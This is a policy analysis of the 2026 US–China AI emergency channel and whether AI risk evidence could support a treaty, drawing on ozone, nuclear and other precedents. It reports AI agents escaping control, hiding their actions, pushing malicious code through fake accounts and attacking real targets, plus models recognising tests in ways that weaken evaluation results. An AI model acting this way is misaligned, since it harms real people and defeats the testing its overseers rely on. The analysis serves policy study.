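Timing is the main reason to doubt that cyberattacks prompted the agreement. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, November 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw a marked rise in attacks by people using AI agents, but dated the rise from September. Officials announced the agreement that month, so most of that evidence came too late to shape it. Earlier attacks could have played a part. But when Bessent brought up cyberattacks after Shenzhen, he blamed "dangerous" Chinese models and used them as a reason for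 American companies to stay ahead.

The timing fits the other explanations, since the UN panel's report, the Hugging Face break-in and METR's investigation all came before the New York talks. Huxiu treats the cargo ship as the direct cause because CNN's story came out two days before the talks, though it acknowledges that neither government has connected the ship to them. Two days is very little time to develop a policy, but American officials could have known about the mistake since the spring.

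There is another reason to doubt that the cargo ship incident led to the channel. Bessent described the channel as a way for each side to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. The Americans preparing to board the ship didn't know that their model had made a mistake, so they would have had nothing to report. The incident is a more plausible cause of two other steps. In September the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), and the statement on military decisions followed in November. But both governments already had reasons to want such measures before the incident.

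No private memos or minutes are available, so the test of insiders' records depends on public remarks. Bessent's reference to runaway agents is the best evidence that the summer's incidents mattered, because the Hugging Face attack had just revealed that kind of danger. He also said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese bank, for example, Beijing might take it for an attack by the American government. Officials may, however, have picked the reasons that sounded best in public.

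The evidence that the experts' warnings led to the agreement is weaker. The agreed text on AI mentions neither of the two assessments. The United States had voted against the UN panel's membership, and Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Experts may still have influenced the agreement indirectly. Officials knew what the agents had done at Hugging Face partly because METR had investigated it, so the incidents and the expert assessments are not entirely separate explanations.

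Governments with the same public information about the incidents reacted differently. The European Commission questioned the companies, California went to court, and the Trump administration opposed international rules. Evidence about runaway agents therefore cannot by itself explain why the United States and China chose a bilateral channel, which their rivalry gave them a special reason to want.

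Trade negotiations alone might have produced some kind of AI dialogue. China's Commerce Ministry said the September discussion was part of the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The summit's eight official results also included tariff cuts and two giant pandas. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Leaders in that position like to have something to announce, and a promise to talk is easy to make. The two governments had also held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, more than two years before the Hugging Face attack.

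There is no good evidence that either side traded an economic concession for the AI agreement. Huxiu reports that the American trade representative said chip export controls were not on the agenda in September. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in data centers abroad.

The trade talks and the incidents probably both contributed. The trade talks provided the occasion and made agreement easy, and the incidents help explain why governments added an emergency channel when they could have just agreed to more talks. It would help to know when an official first proposed the channel. If a draft existed before July 2026, the Hugging Face attack can't have inspired it, although it could still have persuaded the two leaders to accept it.

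## Could evidence about AI work like the earlier cases?

People who want a treaty on frontier AI often point to the ozone negotiations, in which rival governments agreed to restrict a profitable product before scientists had settled what it was doing to the ozone layer. The comparison works fairly well for who would be harmed and who makes the product, but badly for what governments would give up by restricting it. Evidence that an AI system is dangerous can also make governments want it more, a difficulty the ozone negotiators never faced.

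### The argument that it could

An AI agent that escaped its developer's control could damage computers in any country, so rival governments have a common reason to prevent an escape. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) warns that a local failure could spread across national borders. But many other dangers do not threaten all countries equally. For example, a system that finds flaws in banking software helps the country that owns it and threatens everyone else. Each government may also trust its own companies' controls more than those of its rival's companies.

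An AI treaty might need to bind only a few producers. In 2025, American institutions released 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions released 35, and the rest of the world released 13, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). The United States had 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known clusters, and China had 15 percent. CFC production was similarly concentrated, which helped the Montreal Protocol.

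However, other developers are not far behind. The British government's AI Security Institute, or AISI, found that recent open models (which anyone can download and run) perform about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. An agreement that covered only the leading companies would soon be out of date, and nobody can take back a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

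Investigators can also learn a good deal about an incident. In July 2026, AISI was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic, by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. By late October, both AISI and Anthropic had published investigations.

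These investigators had the model and the records of what it did, and they were willing to publish. A government whose banks were damaged by a rival country's AI system might have neither. It would then have to decide whether to believe any account from the rival government or its companies.

Finally, governments already have standing expert bodies, which can take years to set up. The UN panel published its brief on the Hugging Face attack on September 21, about two months after the event. But a panel also needs authority. Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations warns that such institutions wither when they fail to balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy, and the UN has acknowledged conflicts of interest on the panel (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*). No negotiators are under instructions to use the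 panel's findings, whereas the ozone negotiators were instructed to use their scientific assessment.

### The argument that it could not

CFC makers could sell their customers another chemical, but a company that holds back its most capable AI system has only a less capable one to offer. CFCs were also a small part of DuPont's business, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British research institute Chatham House, cites an industry estimate that the largest data center companies would invest $527 billion in 2026.

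AI's benefits are also immediate. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI credits AI with helping radiologists detect breast cancer earlier. The worst harms are still forecasts. A government that agreed to limit AI would be taking benefits away from its own voters to prevent a disaster they might never have experienced.

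This objection is much stronger against a halt to development than against narrower rules. AISI routinely left internet access on during its hacking tests but has stopped doing so. Isolating dangerous tests is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the systems, much as moving nuclear tests underground was a smaller sacrifice than giving up the weapons.

Another problem is that one incident can have several plausible explanations. The UN panel gives two for the Hugging Face attack. The simpler one is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity, which would call for a government standard for isolating tests. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. If that is right, better isolation will not be enough, and governments may need to limit how companies train agents or which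 agents they build.

Measurements settled a similar dispute about the ozone hole, and AI researchers can sometimes run comparable tests. An innocent explanation of the Mythos 5 incident is that the model believed its targets were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* by recreating the test in a simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking weren't real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

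That result suggests the model wasn't simply confused, although its answer to a direct question may not show what it was relying on when it acted. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or greater awareness of being tested.

Developers also produce much of the evidence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that the companies being evaluated largely design the safety tests, and that government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. Outside reviews can have similar limits. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, though it removed nothing.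 The reviewers, who work for the evaluator METR, expect different terms in future.

CFC producers paid for research too, but anyone with the right instrument could measure the ozone layer. Outsiders can't examine a closed AI model this way without its owner's permission. However, AI companies have disclosed many embarrassing incidents themselves, which tobacco companies rarely did.

### Models that suspect a test

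Even an independent tester with full access may get misleading results. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, AISI found that the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of test runs. This figure, which accompanies AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), does not mean that the model was sure it was in a test or that it behaved differently as a result.

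In Anthropic's own audit, researchers used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge scored whether the model's awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge found such a connection in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 5. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

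A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort the results in either direction. It may behave better if it suspects it is being watched, which makes a good result less reassuring. It may also behave worse because it thinks no real people will be hurt, as Mythos 5 often seemed to think, which gives its developer a reason to dismiss a bad result. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence anyway. This seems right, since a model that wrongly decides its targets are simulated can make the same mistake outside a test.

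Test results could be much weaker evidence if a model considers whether it is being tested. Suppose a model does nothing dangerous in 1,000 test runs. If it behaves the same way in real use, testers can be 95 percent confident that it would misbehave less than about 0.3 percent of the time. But suppose it considered the possibility of a test in 960 of those runs, and nobody knows whether this improved its behavior. Only the other 40 runs show how it behaves when it doesn't consider that possibility, and 40 clean runs can rule out only rates above about 7 percent with the same confidence.

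Any treaty that required AI systems to pass a test before release would have a serious problem if the systems changed their behavior to influence the result. Whaling data did not have this problem, although companies and governments could falsify their catch records.

### Waiting for clear evidence

AI improves faster than governments negotiate, which is part of the reason for the UN panel's evidence dilemma, that clear evidence may come too late to act on. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. The ozone negotiators took 30 months to go from the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol. If AI talks took as long and the trend continued, systems that could complete one-hour tasks at the start would be able to complete tasks of 20 to 180 hours by the end.

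Acting early also has risks. Governments might define a dangerous system by its score on a test, and every new system might then get nearly full marks. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that models already score this high on many standard tests, which can no longer distinguish a very capable model from an even better one. It calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and suggests more realistic tests, research into models' inner workings, and monitoring after release. These would shorten the delay, but some harms will still become visible only after companies release the systems that cause them.

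Governments could restrict CFCs before scientists had settled the cause of the ozone hole, partly because scientists had a specific theory of how CFCs destroy ozone. Chemists could measure the reactions in a laboratory and estimate how much ozone a given amount of CFCs would destroy. The estimates were often wrong, but governments could still use them in their calculations. Governments have no comparable theory for estimating how likely a more capable AI system is to escape control.

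The low cost of replacing CFCs mattered at least as much, and governments' ability to tighten the protocol later by vote also helped. An AI agreement could adopt the voting rule fairly easily, but it can't match the low cost unless it is limited to cheap measures.

### When evidence speeds up a race

For AI, the condition for when a treaty is worth joining needs another term:

probability of harm × damage avoided > cost of complying + strategic advantage given up

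Strategic advantage is the power over rivals that a state expects from having the most capable AI. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, the United States and China are competing for a lead that no rival could match, and both see losing as an existential risk. A treaty that stops both sides takes away a state's chance of winning but protects it from losing. The new term is therefore the expected gain from winning minus the expected harm from losing. It is positive for a state that is ahead and negative for one behind.

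Suppose, with invented numbers, that Leader has a 60 percent chance of winning the race and Follower 40 percent. Either country would gain $500 billion by winning and lose $500 billion by losing, so a halt would cost Leader an expected $100 billion. It would also cost Leader $150 billion in ordinary benefits from AI. Officials believe there is a 5 percent chance that an uncontrolled system will do $6 trillion of damage to each country. The halt would remove this danger, saving Leader an expected $300 billion. That is more than the $250 billion Leader would give up, so it should agree.

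Then a test shows that a new system can break into almost any computer network. Officials double their estimate of the chance of disaster to 10 percent, which raises the expected saving from a halt to $600 billion. But they also realize how much damage such a system could do to a rival, and now put both the gain from winning and the cost of losing at $3 trillion. A halt would cost Leader $600 billion in strategic advantage and $150 billion in ordinary benefits, which is more than the expected saving, so Leader refuses, even though Follower wants the halt more than before.

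The finding also gives both countries a reason to hurry. Suppose either can spend $100 billion to raise its chance of winning by 10 percentage points. Before the test, winning instead of losing was worth $1 trillion, so the extra chance was worth $100 billion, which only covered the spending and not the danger of rushing. After the test, the extra chance is worth $600 billion. Rushing is then worthwhile even if it adds 2 percentage points to the chance of disaster, at an expected cost of $120 billion.

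If both countries rush, their chances of winning return to 60 and 40 percent. Each has spent $100 billion and faces another 4 percentage points of danger, an expected cost of $240 billion. Each is therefore $340 billion worse off than if neither had rushed.

An agreement not to rush would save each country that $340 billion without changing Leader's lead. The finding that made a halt impossible is therefore also a reason for a more modest agreement. But either side could gain $380 billion by secretly breaking the agreement, so it would depend on each being able to check the other.

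The example assumes that the winner can control what it builds. If officials doubled their estimate of the chance of disaster but left the prize at $500 billion, Leader would save $600 billion by giving up $250 billion, so a halt would look better than before. Evidence that AI is powerful can therefore have the opposite effect on a treaty from evidence that its owners can't control it. Evidence of poor control resembles the doubts about the usefulness of biological weapons that helped persuade Nixon to give them up.

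The Hugging Face attack was evidence that AI agents can be skilled at hacking and that they can do it without permission. As with nuclear winter, officials can draw whichever lesson suits their existing policy. The American treasury secretary has cited AI's dangers as a reason both to talk to China and to stay ahead of it.

### What a warning shot can do

Many writers on AI policy expect governments to act only after a limited disaster makes the danger concrete. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that international rules for AI have stalled because the main powers' interests conflict, not because nobody foresaw the risks. They don't want a crisis, but they think one could briefly make cooperation possible, so they urge governments to prepare treaty texts and emergency powers in advance.

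Governments have responded unevenly to nuclear accidents. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 released little radiation and led to no treaty. The Chernobyl accident in April 1986 contaminated much of Europe, and governments adopted two conventions within five months. The Fukushima accident in 2011 received the same severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a nonbinding international action plan.

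The Chernobyl conventions concerned warning other countries of accidents and helping them respond. They did not limit what reactors a country could build. The emergency channel that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 is a similar but much vaguer commitment.

Other shocks led to less international action. In May 2017, malicious software called WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, disrupted British hospitals and did an estimated $8 billion in damage worldwide. Britain reorganized its response to cyberattacks, but Wilkinson and colleagues find that little international governance followed, because no institution had jurisdiction or a plan ready. COVID-19 killed at least seven million people, but governments didn't adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, more than five years after the emergency began, and they did so without the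 United States.

These cases suggest that a shock is more likely to produce an agreement when the damage crosses borders, its cause is clear and an existing organization can host the talks. But such lists are drawn up in hindsight from a few famous events. When a shock doesn't produce an agreement, a writer who expects shocks to work can nearly always find a missing condition or decide that the shock wasn't big enough.

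The lessons from individual cases can also conflict. The Chatham House paper concludes from the 2008 financial crisis that a crisis that hurts all the major powers equally offers the best prospects for comprehensive rules. It concludes from WannaCry that narrow technical crises may be easier to coordinate on than broad disruption. Both could be true, but three case studies can't show which lesson would matter more for AI.

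Governments also probably do not always need a crisis to reach an agreement. The Biological Weapons Convention did not follow a biological attack, and governments had scheduled the ozone talks before they heard of the ozone hole. The main states gave up little under either agreement. A crisis might matter more when states have to give up more, but Chernobyl is weak evidence for this because states also gave up little by promising to report accidents.

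The Chatham House paper came out in March 2026, before that summer's AI incidents. Internationally, those incidents have so far led to little more than the emergency channel. A bigger shock might produce binding limits, but it could also lead each country to blame the other's companies and hurry to get ahead.

### The closest precedents

No single case matches AI well.

| Feature | Closest case | Similarity |
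|---|---|---|
| Who would suffer from a loss of control | Ozone | Every country is exposed, whoever caused the damage |
| Number of producers | Ozone | A few companies in a few countries, though others are catching up |
| Cost of a broad limit | Kyoto Protocol | Much of the economy would be affected, with no cheap substitute |
| Strategic value | Nuclear testing | Rivals want the technology even while they fear it |
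| Cause of the incidents | The ozone hole in 1986 | Several explanations fit, and researchers are testing them |
| Control of the evidence | Whaling | Those who want to continue hold much of the data |
| Checking compliance | Biological weapons | Inspectors would need to see secret work and judge its purpose |

Checking compliance may be somewhat easier for AI than for biological weapons. The largest data centers are hard to hide, as the radars for missile defense were. But a satellite can't show whether a data center is training a dangerous system or answering customers' questions. Finding out could require access to the training process or the model itself, which Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot accept. American companies would probably object too, since they guard the same information from competitors.
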